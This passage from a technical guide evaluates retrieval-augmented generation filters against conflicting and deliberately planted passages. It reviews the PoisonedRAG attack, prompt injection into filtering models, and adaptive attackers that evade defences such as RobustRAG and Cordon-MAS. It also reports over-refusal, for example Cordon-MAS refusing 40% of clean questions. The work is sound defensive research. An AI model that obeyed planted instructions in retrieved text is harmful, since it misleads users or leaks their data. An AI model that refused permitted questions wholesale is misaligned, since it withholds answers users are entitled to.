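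Even the ranking of methods can depend on the search method. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares several defences by the quality of their top five passages on MS-MARCO. With one search method, ReliabilityRAG scored 0.42 and InstructRAG, which asks the model to explain how the evidence supports its answer, scored 0.35. With another, both scored 0.40. Some studies report only retrieval scores like these. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026), for example, leaves its filters' effect on answers to later work.

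### Counting the answers

The system can answer correctly, repeat the false claim, give some other wrong answer, or abstain. The builder should report the rate of each outcome separately for conflicting and clean sets, because a filter can improve the answers on one set and harm them on the other.

The attack success rate is not enough by itself, because it counts only answers that repeat the attacker's claim, and a system that always abstains would score zero. Liang and colleagues found that their two answer measures could rank models in opposite orders. Among eight answering models given conflicting passages, ChatGLM 6B was the best at separating true statements from false ones (an F1 score of 0.60), but it also had the highest attack success rate, 45%. Baichuan 13B had the lowest attack success rate, 13%, and an F1 of 0.48. Part of the reason may be that the researchers measured attack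 success by looking for the attacker's keywords in the response, so an answer that quotes a false claim to reject it could count as a success for the attacker.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many answers changed. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* therefore counts the errors that a change corrects ("recovery") and the correct answers that it spoils ("damage"). Out of 1,000 questions, a filter that corrects 60 answers and spoils 40 has the same net gain as one that corrects 20 and spoils none. The 40 spoiled answers are worth reading because they may share a cause that the builder can fix.

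### Four comparisons

A filter's accuracy means little on its own. At least four other runs with the same questions, retrieved passages and answering model are useful for comparison.

**No filter.** This run shows whether the filter improves the system at all.

The random-removal run removes as many passages from each set as the filter does, but picks them at random. It shows how much of the gain comes from having fewer passages. On TruthfulQA, for example, filtering by Llama 2-Chat's own verdicts did no better than random removal. A single random draw can do well by luck, so it is better to average several.

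**A perfect filter.** A program uses the labels to remove exactly the false passages and leaves everything else. The result is the most that a conflict filter could achieve with that answering model. It can be lower than the gold-only score, because irrelevant and out-of-scope passages stay in. The builder can then report the share of the possible gain that the filter achieved:

(filter − no filter) / (perfect filter − no filter)

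With **a sceptical instruction**, the answering model receives every passage and a warning that some may be false or may not apply to the question. Adding the warning takes almost no computation, so a filter that works no better than it isn't worth running.

Wang and colleagues tested an instruction close to the last of these. They told the models to use only passages that apply to the question, not to correct them from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable passages were missing or in conflict. When the models had one gold and one false passage, the instruction lowered misled answers from 21.0% to 12.6%, but abstentions rose from 1.7% to 44.5% and correct answers fell from 77.1% to 42.3%. Accuracy also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%, when the models had only the gold passage.

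Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. On the sets with a gold and a false passage, the instruction loses about 34.8 correct answers per hundred and avoids 7.9 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if c is greater than 34.8/7.9, or about 4.4. A wrong answer might be that bad when the question is about a medical dosage, but probably not when it is about a basketball result.

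The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Under the instruction, Qwen3-8B abstained on 92% of these conflicts and the larger Qwen3-32B on 7%. The test is a little unfair to sceptical prompts in general, because the instruction required the model to abstain in a conflict and prohibited it from using its memory. A developer could instead ask the model to choose the better-supported claim and to use its memory.

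### SafeRAG's comparison of filters

Liang and colleagues varied the filter itself. They took Chinese news from August and September 2024, had the language model DeepSeek write questions about it, and kept 100 questions after checking them by hand. They then created four kinds of attack passage:

- passages that repeat one part of the answer, to crowd out the rest
- passages that contradict a gold passage
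- passages with a hidden advertisement
- a fake security warning, which claims that the other passages are distorted and tells the model to refuse to answer

The paper compared three settings. The first had no filter. In the second, a model dropped passages that did not support an answer. The paper calls this filter NLI, although it is a prompted language model, not the small classifier described earlier. In the third, a model replaced the passages with a summary of the useful information.

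Advertisements and fake warnings succeeded about as often with the filter that dropped passages as with no filter. The summariser helped against both because its summaries tended to leave them out. But it made answers worse for repetitive passages and contradictions, because the summaries also lost details that the answer needed. No setting was best against every attack, so a builder should report results for each kind of bad passage instead of one average.

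The NLI filter is weak partly because its prompt instructs the model to keep any passage that even partly supports answering the question, which makes it a relevance filter. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a filter instructed to look for conflicts would work.

### The break-even share of conflicts

A filter helps with conflicting document sets and does some harm to clean ones, so its overall value depends on how common conflicts are. The following example uses invented numbers.

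The answering model is right 90% of the time on clean sets, 55% on conflicting sets and 25% on sets without the gold passage. The filter removes the gold passage from 5% of all sets. When it keeps the gold passage in a conflicting set, it removes the conflict 70% of the time, and accuracy on the resulting clean sets is 90%.

On clean sets, accuracy with the filter is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 25% = 86.75%

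which is a loss of L = 3.25 points. On conflicting sets, it is

0.95 × (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 55%) + 0.05 × 25% = 76.8%

which is a gain of G = 21.8 points.

| Questions in conflict | No filter | With filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79.5% | 83.8% | +4.3 points |
| 5% | 88.3% | 86.3% | −2.0 points |

The same filter is clearly useful in one system and harmful in the other. If b is the share of questions with conflicting passages, the overall change in accuracy is

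bG − (1 − b)L

The filter breaks even when this is zero, which gives

b = L / (L + G) = 3.25 / (3.25 + 21.8) ≈ 13%

The system performs better without the filter when fewer than 13% of questions have conflicting documents. A perfect filter would reach 90% in both rows, so when 30% of questions have conflicting documents, this filter achieves about 41% of the possible gain.

When conflicts are rare, reducing the loss of gold passages makes the filter more useful than clearing more conflicts does. If the filter lost gold in 2% of sets instead of 5%, the break-even share would fall to about 5%. Raising the share of conflicts it clears from 70% to 90% would only lower the break-even share to about 10%.

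Filters with the same retrieval accuracy (RA) can have different break-even shares. If each set has one gold passage and each conflicting set also has one false passage, the filter above has an RA of (0.95 + 0.70)/2 = 0.825. A more aggressive filter that keeps 75% of gold passages and removes 90% of false ones has the same RA, but its break-even share is about 50%.

The same calculation works with published results. On RealtimeQA, with a false passage ranked first, ReliabilityRAG loses 1 point on clean sets and gains 25 on attacked ones, so the break-even share is about 4%. On Natural Questions, with a false passage ranked last, it loses 0.6 points and gains 2.2, so the share is about 21%. Differences this small are uncertain, but they show that a filter's break-even share isn't the same for every collection.

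The value of b has to come from the live system, because test sets usually contain far more conflicts than real traffic. This difference also affects a detector's precision, which depends on how common conflicts are. Such test sets can still be used to estimate G, as long as the builder then weights G and L by the share of conflicts in live traffic.

### Time and money

The answering model can't start until the filter finishes, so the filter's whole running time adds to the user's wait. The builder should measure the slowest few per cent of requests as well as the median, because a long set of documents or a repeated call to the filter can make a request much slower than usual.

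The filter also reads every passage, but it saves the answering model from reading the ones it removes. Suppose a set contains T tokens and the filter keeps a share k of them. If the filter's price per input token is f and the answering model's is a, the input cost changes by

fT − (1 − k)aT

This is negative only if f/a is less than 1 − k. A filter that removes a fifth of the text therefore saves money on input only if its price per token is less than a fifth of the answering model's. If the same model does both jobs, the input cost rises by 80%.

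The tokens a filter generates while reasoning can cost more than the tokens it reads. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer their 144 questions without search, high reasoning effort raised its total output from 2,500 tokens to 568,400, which added about 3,900 tokens, or about 4 cents, per question. They measured this for answering, but a filter that reasons before it chooses will have the same kind of cost. If the filter in the invented example cost 4 cents per question, each additional correct answer would cost about 94 cents when 30% of questions have conflicting documents. When only 5% do, the company would pay 4 cents per question and get fewer correct answers than without the filter.

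### Building a test set

A good test set varies the passages while keeping the question the same, so any change in the score must come from the context. *Don't Pick a Winner* does this with a benchmark called GRACE, in which the context for each question is right, missing, wrong, or both right and wrong. The methods tested did well with either right contexts or wrong ones, but not both. A test with only one kind of context would not have shown this. A builder can make the same four kinds of context for each question and use them to measure the accuracies needed for the break-even calculation.

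Liang and colleagues found that noise added to the collection had only about a 50% chance of coming up in the search. To measure the filter, it is therefore better to add false passages directly to the search results. The risk to users also depends on whether the search finds the false passages, so a test of that risk should add them to the collection instead.

#### Contradictions that are too blunt

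Reversing a sentence in a true passage is an easy way to make a false one, but the result may be more obviously false than anything in the real collection. Liang and colleagues had people with a background in journalism write the contradictions by making the smallest change that would work. One gold passage gives a 61% chance of a small interest rate cut and a 39% chance of a larger one. The annotators changed these to 69% and 31%, which still add up to 100%. They also had to leave key facts unchanged. Changing the month of the meeting, for example, could make the passage about a different meeting, so it would no longer contradict the original.

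A language model can do some of the checking. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a model checked whether each false answer differed from the right one but would seem plausible to an uninformed reader, and whether any outdated document was labelled as outdated. The researchers corrected the failures by hand and ran the check again.

For a company's own documents, it may be best to look for false answers that already exist. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) found 326 of these traps in an existing collection. For each target question, two search methods retrieved candidates, and a language model kept documents that were on the same topic as a gold document but gave the wrong version, date or decision. The selection did not use the scores of the systems under test. If a test includes only traps that misled the current system, a new system will tend to look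 better partly by chance.

#### Sets solved by picking the newest document

Hu and colleagues examined two benchmarks of changing facts, LongSeal and HoH-QA, and found that almost all the distractors were older than the gold documents. A program that always picks the newest document would therefore do very well on both without understanding the text. A filter could learn this shortcut and then fail when someone republishes an old page with a new date.

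The builder can detect this problem by running a few simple rules on the test set, such as picking the newest passage, the first passage or the most common answer. If a simple rule scores about as well as the filter, the set is too easy or too uniform. TREKBENCH-CTRL includes newer pages that are wrong or answer a different question, so a filter can't rely on picking the newest passage. Some models rely on dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of gold and outdated pages without changing the text, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

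#### Reference answers that have expired

If a fact changes after someone writes the reference answer, a good filter loses a point for keeping the new page, while a filter that keeps the old page gains one. Most of the annotation errors that Hu and colleagues found came from facts that had changed. Even a few outdated reference answers could hide or reverse a two-point difference between filters.

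The simplest precaution is to store a date and a copy of the gold page with every answer, ask the question "as of" that date, and recheck the answers before each major test. Invented private facts never go out of date, but they can't test a filter that relies on memory.

#### Judges from the same model family

A language model often judges whether answers are right. If it is related to the filter or the answering model, it may mark that model's mistakes as correct. In SafeRAG, DeepSeek helped write the questions, was one of the answering models and judged all the answers. On contradictions, its judgements agreed with people's at least 98% of the time, so any bias there was probably small, but other tests can't assume the same. *SciToT* (2026), a dataset for finding half-remembered scientific papers, follows the common practice of using a judge from a different model family.

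A judge from a different model family isn't necessarily reliable, though. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 check 1,100 candidate questions for faults. The models flagged 118 and 239 questions, with only 91 in common. A human reviewer checked all 266 flagged questions and kept 155 because the reported fault wasn't real. Relying on either model alone would have meant discarding many good questions, and which ones would have depended on the model. Using short answers that a program can compare with a list avoids much of this problem, and people can check a sample of the other answers.

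### How many questions a two-point change needs

Comparing a filter with no filter on the same questions is a paired comparison. Only questions that one version answers correctly and the other doesn't can show which is better. The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's test. Let d be the share of questions on which the two versions differ in this way and δ the change in accuracy to detect. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of questions is about

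n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/δ² ≈ 7.85 × d/δ²

| Questions on which the versions differ | Needed to detect 2 points | Smallest change detectable with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 10% | About 2,000 | 6.3 points |
| 20% | About 3,900 | 8.9 points |

In the invented example where 30% of questions have conflicting documents, the filter changes whether the answer is right for about 10% of questions, and detecting the 4.3-point gain would take roughly 420 questions. When 5% have conflicting documents, the filter changes whether the answer is right for about 4% of questions, and detecting the two-point loss would take about 850. Both sample sizes are minimums because models also change some answers at random.

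Many published tests are much smaller. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns that in its own field, a report of "no significant difference" on 200 questions establishes very little. SafeRAG has 100 questions, and TREKBENCH-CTRL has 144. On TREKBENCH-CTRL, GPT-5.4-mini did 9.0 points worse when off-scope pages were added to the outdated ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 16.7. That is enough to show a drop, but not how large it was. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) had already pointed out that small test sets can reliably detect only large improvements.

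Online calculators can give the wrong number of questions for a paired comparison of two models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which the models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, their results have a correlation of 0.30, and the comparison needs 1,028 questions. Someone who takes the output of a common calculator for unpaired samples and multiplies it by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing gets 515, about half the right number. Ignoring the pairing gives too high a number instead. For 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, a standard unpaired formula gave a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test needed.

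When the budget for new questions runs out, having the model answer each existing question several times can reduce the noise from its varying answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of repeated answers in its sample-size formula.

Questions also provide less information when they resemble each other. The 959 questions in MisleadQA include 400 about minimum wages in 43 American states and the District of Columbia, so Wang and colleagues grouped related questions before calculating their intervals. With the gold passage present, false passages misled the models 20.1 points more often than out-of-scope ones did. The interval for that difference was 17.6 to 22.6 points with 489 groups. It widened to 9.1 to 28.1 points when they also merged groups that shared documents, which reduced the number of groups to 132. A builder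 who generates ten questions from each of 100 documents should likewise not treat them as 1,000 independent questions.

The break-even share has a margin of error, mostly because the filter rarely loses a gold passage. If the filter in the invented example lost gold in 10 of 200 clean sets, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even share would be between about 8% and 23%. That range is too wide to decide whether to use the filter in a system where conflicts affect 10% or 15% of questions. Adding clean sets to the test would narrow it most.

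## Guarding against passages planted to deceive

Many of the calculations so far treat a filter's mistakes as independent. If a filter misses 10% of false passages and its misses are independent, it will miss three out of three only once in a thousand cases. But if one person wrote all three after finding a style the filter accepts, the filter could miss all three almost every time.

Agreement also becomes weaker evidence, because one person can write several passages that support each other, as P3, P6 and P7 do in the larger version of the WNBA example. The filtering model has to read the hostile text, which may contain instructions to the model (prompt injection). *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes how such instructions can lead a model that compares passages to prefer the one that contains them.

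### What the attacker can insert and know

Judging a defence requires stating what the attacker can do. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a very strong attacker, who can insert up to k′ passages, with any content and at any rank, among the k search results. Each inserted passage pushes out a genuine one. The attacker also knows the user's question, the whole collection, the model and the defence, but in the main version of the attack can't edit the genuine passages.

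Even so, the attacker must be limited to a few planted passages. Xiang and colleagues point out that if planted passages are as common as useful honest ones, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. They don't count search rank or dates as evidence, since an attacker can manipulate both. In the datasets that Shen and colleagues used for ReliabilityRAG, only two or three passages in ten contained the answer, so this limit allows at most one or two planted passages.

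Researchers have tested most defences against the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). The attack had high success rates on several datasets and language models with five texts planted per question in a collection of millions.

Some of these tests were too easy. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) lists the planted passages used in 21 published evaluations. In several, including those of TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG and the RAGDefender system described below, the passages contained a recognisable pattern that the attack's published code adds. A filter could do well by detecting that pattern, which another attacker's passages might not contain.

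Some of the evaluations also give no false-positive rate, which can hide a serious fault. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that TrustRAG flagged many honest texts as planted. In their paper on Cordon-MAS, Yu and colleagues found that TrustRAG blocked 27% of clean questions but only 12% of attacked ones.

### FilterRAG

FilterRAG, by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looks for passages that concentrate unusually heavily on the question and one answer to it. A small language model first answers the question from each passage separately. The program then computes

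density = (occurrences of words that match the question or that answer) / (distinct words in the passage)

Words with similar meanings count as matches. The filter drops every passage with a density of 0.2 or more.

In the main test, the filter received two planted and two clean passages for each question, and up to two of the remaining passages went to the answering model. On MS-MARCO, GPT-4 answered 85.1% of the questions correctly with clean passages, 17.3% under attack, and 84.0% under attack with the filter. The attack success rate fell from 82.4% to 9.0%. These results depended heavily on the threshold:

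| Threshold | Planted share of the passages that GPT-4 received | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

The best threshold would probably differ for another collection, because density doesn't measure whether a passage is false. In the WNBA example, P2 has six distinct words apart from "the", and five match the question or the answer "Detroit Shock", for a density of 0.83. P3 has nine distinct words apart from "the" and "in", and five match the question or "Los Angeles Sparks", for a density of 0.56. The true passage, P2, therefore looks more suspicious than the false one. Longer passages would have lower densities, but the filter could remove many good passages from a collection of short, direct answers.

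A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a small classifier that also uses other statistics. It was slightly more accurate in most tests, but it needs labelled examples of planted passages. *RAGuard* (2026) argues that filters trained on such examples, or built on fixed rules, fail against new styles of attack. Edemacu and colleagues tested both versions only against PoisonedRAG, so their results don't show whether either version has this weakness.

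### RAGDefender

RAGDefender, by Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, calls no language model at all. It relies on the tendency of planted passages to resemble each other. For questions that one passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It turns the passages into vectors and sorts them into two clusters.
2. It finds the five most distinctive words in the set and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If more than half do, it assumes that the larger cluster is the planted one. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller one is. The size of that cluster, N, is its estimate of the number of planted passages.
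3. It finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if N is 1.
4. It scores each passage by adding up the squares of its similarities in those pairs, and removes the N passages with the highest scores.

Filtering can work even when most passages are planted, where a vote between passages would fail. On Natural Questions, with four times as many planted passages as clean ones, filtering cut the attack success rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. Filtering and answering together took about 0.8 seconds per question, and the filter needed no graphics processor.

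The filter's success depends on how similar the planted passages are to one another. On MS-MARCO, their average similarity was 0.976 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.309 for the clean passages. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that planted passages are not guaranteed to be this similar. The filter also helped much less in BlendedRAG, an existing RAG system. With six times as many planted passages as clean ones, it lowered the average attack success rate only from 90% to 62%.

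The method's first two steps also make the filter remove at least one passage from every set, even a clean one, because neither cluster can be empty and so N is always at least 1. In the tests, accuracy on clean sets from Natural Questions fell by at most 2%, but each of those questions had one gold passage and four irrelevant ones. If several genuine passages give the same answer in similar words, the filter will tend to remove them.

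### RobustRAG

RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, doesn't try to identify planted passages. It limits how much each one can affect the answer:

1. The system divides the k passages into groups of ω neighbours, which makes ⌈k/ω⌉ groups.
2. The model answers the question separately from each group.
3. A program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those with high counts.
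4. The model writes the final answer from these keywords without receiving the passages.

Another version combines the groups' predictions for each next word instead of counting keywords.

With each WNBA passage in its own group, "Detroit Shock" gets two votes, from P1 and P2, and "Los Angeles Sparks" gets one from P3, as long as the model identifies P5 as being about 2002. With groups of two, P1 and P2 share one vote, so the result is a tie. Larger groups need fewer model calls and let the model combine facts from neighbouring passages, but they can reduce several genuine passages to a single vote.

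Because each group's influence is limited, Xiang and colleagues can calculate for some questions that no set of k′ planted passages would make the answer wrong. They focus on one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, the system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and the guarantee covered 38%. The method can't prove that the other 62% are safe, though they aren't necessarily vulnerable. Actual attacks succeeded about 10% of the time, down from over 90%.

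The guarantee is useful because it doesn't depend on the researchers having thought of the best attack, but it disappears when planted passages outnumber useful ones. When Kim and colleagues tested RobustRAG with four planted passages for every clean one, attacks on Gemini still succeeded 69% of the time.

### Filtering by attention

Current language models compute attention weights, which roughly indicate how much the model draws on each part of its input as it writes each word. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) use these weights to find passages with an unusually large influence on the answer. Their filter adds up the attention from the answer to each passage and converts the totals to percentages. If the variance of these percentages is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest percentage and checks again, up to a fixed number of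 removals.

Suppose there are ten passages, one with a share of x% and the other nine with equal shares. The variance is then

(x − 10)²/9

which reaches 26.2 when x is about 25. One passage therefore has to attract about a quarter of the attention, or two and a half times an equal share, before the filter removes it.

The table gives results on RealtimeQA with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. The RobustRAG rows use keyword counting.

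| Answering model | Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 72.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Attention filter | 64.0% | 56.8% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 56.0% | 55.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | None | 69.8% | 55.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | Attention filter | 63.0% | 61.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | RobustRAG | 64.2% | 62.6% | 4.0% |

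When there was no attack, the attention filter preserved much more of Mistral-7B's accuracy than RobustRAG did. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG did slightly better on all three measures. GPT-4o's attention weights aren't public, so Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B's instead, and the two models may not rely on the same passages. Combining the two defences worked better than RobustRAG with keyword counting alone in all 18 settings they compared.

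These tests gave the filter an advantage because it could remove at most one passage, the same number that was planted. In a live system, nobody knows in advance how many passages are planted. The method also assumes that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer. If P1 were the only one, it could receive a large share of the attention, and the filter might remove it.

### Cordon-MAS

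The defences above either delete passages or limit their votes, but the model still answers from raw text. Yu and colleagues designed Cordon-MAS so that the model that writes the final answer never receives any. It divides the work among four agents, each a separate call to a language model:

1. The Extractor reads the passages and turns relevant statements into short records with an entity, a relation, an object and a source.
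2. The Auditor compares the records and rejects the risky ones.
3. The Gate decides whether the remaining records are sufficient to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from those records alone.

The Auditor rejects a claim if its risk score is above 0.65. The score is

R = I × (1 − S)

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of other documents' claims about the same entity that agree with it. In the original WNBA example, no other passage supports P3, so S is 0. If removing P3's claim changes the answer a lot, so that I is 0.8, then R is also 0.8 and the Auditor rejects it.

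Across five datasets, attacks on Cordon-MAS succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG and 27.5% with no defence. But Cordon-MAS refused to answer 40% of clean questions. On the three datasets with accuracy figures, it answered an average of about 56% of questions correctly (the share answered multiplied by the share of those answers that were correct), compared with 60% for the undefended system. Most of its failures were refusals instead of wrong answers. It took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

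Yu and colleagues attribute the protection to keeping raw text away from the Synthesizer. Their own results make that explanation hard to accept without qualification. Removing the Auditor raised the attack success rate to 41%, well above the rate with no defence, even though the Synthesizer still received only short records. The false claims reached it in those records. Keeping out raw text should block hidden instructions and persuasive wording, but the system still needs a good detector to keep out false claims.

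### Attackers who know the defence

Yu and colleagues object that an attacker can adapt to whatever a filter looks for. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes the same point about defences that use only surface features of the text, since the attacker controls those features. Researchers have already published attacks designed to survive filters. Yu and colleagues' weaker objection, that a model may detect a contradiction and still follow the planted claim, doesn't apply to filters that delete passages.

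Several defences have been tested against both kinds of attacker. They include *TRIS* (2026), a filter whose three layers check a passage's position among the search vectors, its internal structure and its consistency. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defence | Dataset | Ordinary attack | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | MS-MARCO | 4–10% | Up to 15% |
| Attention filter | Several | 5–7% on average | Up to 35% |
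| TRIS | Natural Questions | 3% | 32%, or 15% with the consistency layer |
| Cordon-MAS | SciFact (scientific claims) | 2% | 47%, or 27% with a check against the model's memory |

The attacks differ, so the table can't rank the defences, but each did worse against an informed attacker. Cordon-MAS did so when several planted passages supported each other. If P6 and P7 repeat P3's claim and only P5's claim about 2002 differs, S is 2/3 and R can't exceed 1/3, so the Auditor accepts the false claim. (Its 2% may be optimistic even for ordinary attacks, because Yu and colleagues also give 26.5% as the result for a second sample of SciFact questions.)

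However, the adaptive attacks on the attention filter required full access to the model and the honest passages. They also took up to 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, per question, so Choudhary and colleagues tested only 20 questions per dataset. Resisting informed attackers can also be slow, as the consistency layer in TRIS adds 16 to 19 seconds per question.

Choudhary and colleagues reply to the objection with a more general argument. If most of the passages support the correct answer, a planted passage can change the answer only if it has more than its share of influence. A planted passage that succeeds must therefore differ from the genuine ones in some way, however well the attacker hides the difference. They concede that finding the difference might take an impractical amount of computation.

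This argument is convincing for settled facts with several honest sources. It is much weaker just after a fact changes, because the first page with the new information also differs from the others, yet it should have the most influence on the answer. The argument doesn't apply when most of the passages are planted, so the system needs some evidence that the attacker could not have written.

### Safeguards outside the text

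The most direct safeguard is to control who can add or edit documents. If only a few trusted accounts can, an attacker must compromise one before planting anything. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also lists fine-grained authorisation for retrieved knowledge as a layer of defence. A builder could, for example, keep text from public forms in a separate collection that the system doesn't search when answering questions about company policy.

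The survey lists provenance controls as another layer, and Yu and colleagues recommend provenance as a remedy for planted passages that agree with each other. The system should record which account added each document, when, and from where, and store this separately from the text so that nothing written in a passage can change the record. The filter can then count sources instead of passages. If one account added P3, P6 and P7, the Sparks have one source instead of three, and the Shock win two to one if P1 and P2 came from different accounts. An attacker with several accounts could still get a majority, so access control has to come first.

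The filtering model should have no tools, such as web access, email or the ability to edit files. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a passage containing an instruction to send the user's search history to an outside address. A filter might try to follow that instruction, but it could not send anything without tools.

The filter should output only passage identifiers, as in the template by Hu and colleagues, and a program should discard anything else. The filter then can't pass hidden instructions to the answering model in its own words. Five passages allow only 32 possible selections, so a hijacked filter can at worst choose the most harmful one. The program can limit this damage, for example by sending the passages to a person or another model if the filter rejects more than half of them.

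The template needs one change if outsiders can edit the collection. When the filter returns no valid identifier, the system should answer from memory or abstain instead of restoring all the passages, as the template does now. Otherwise, an attacker who can disrupt the filter's output can switch off the filter. An attacker could still cause refusals after this change, but those are easier to notice than false answers, and the log will show which passages were in the set each time.
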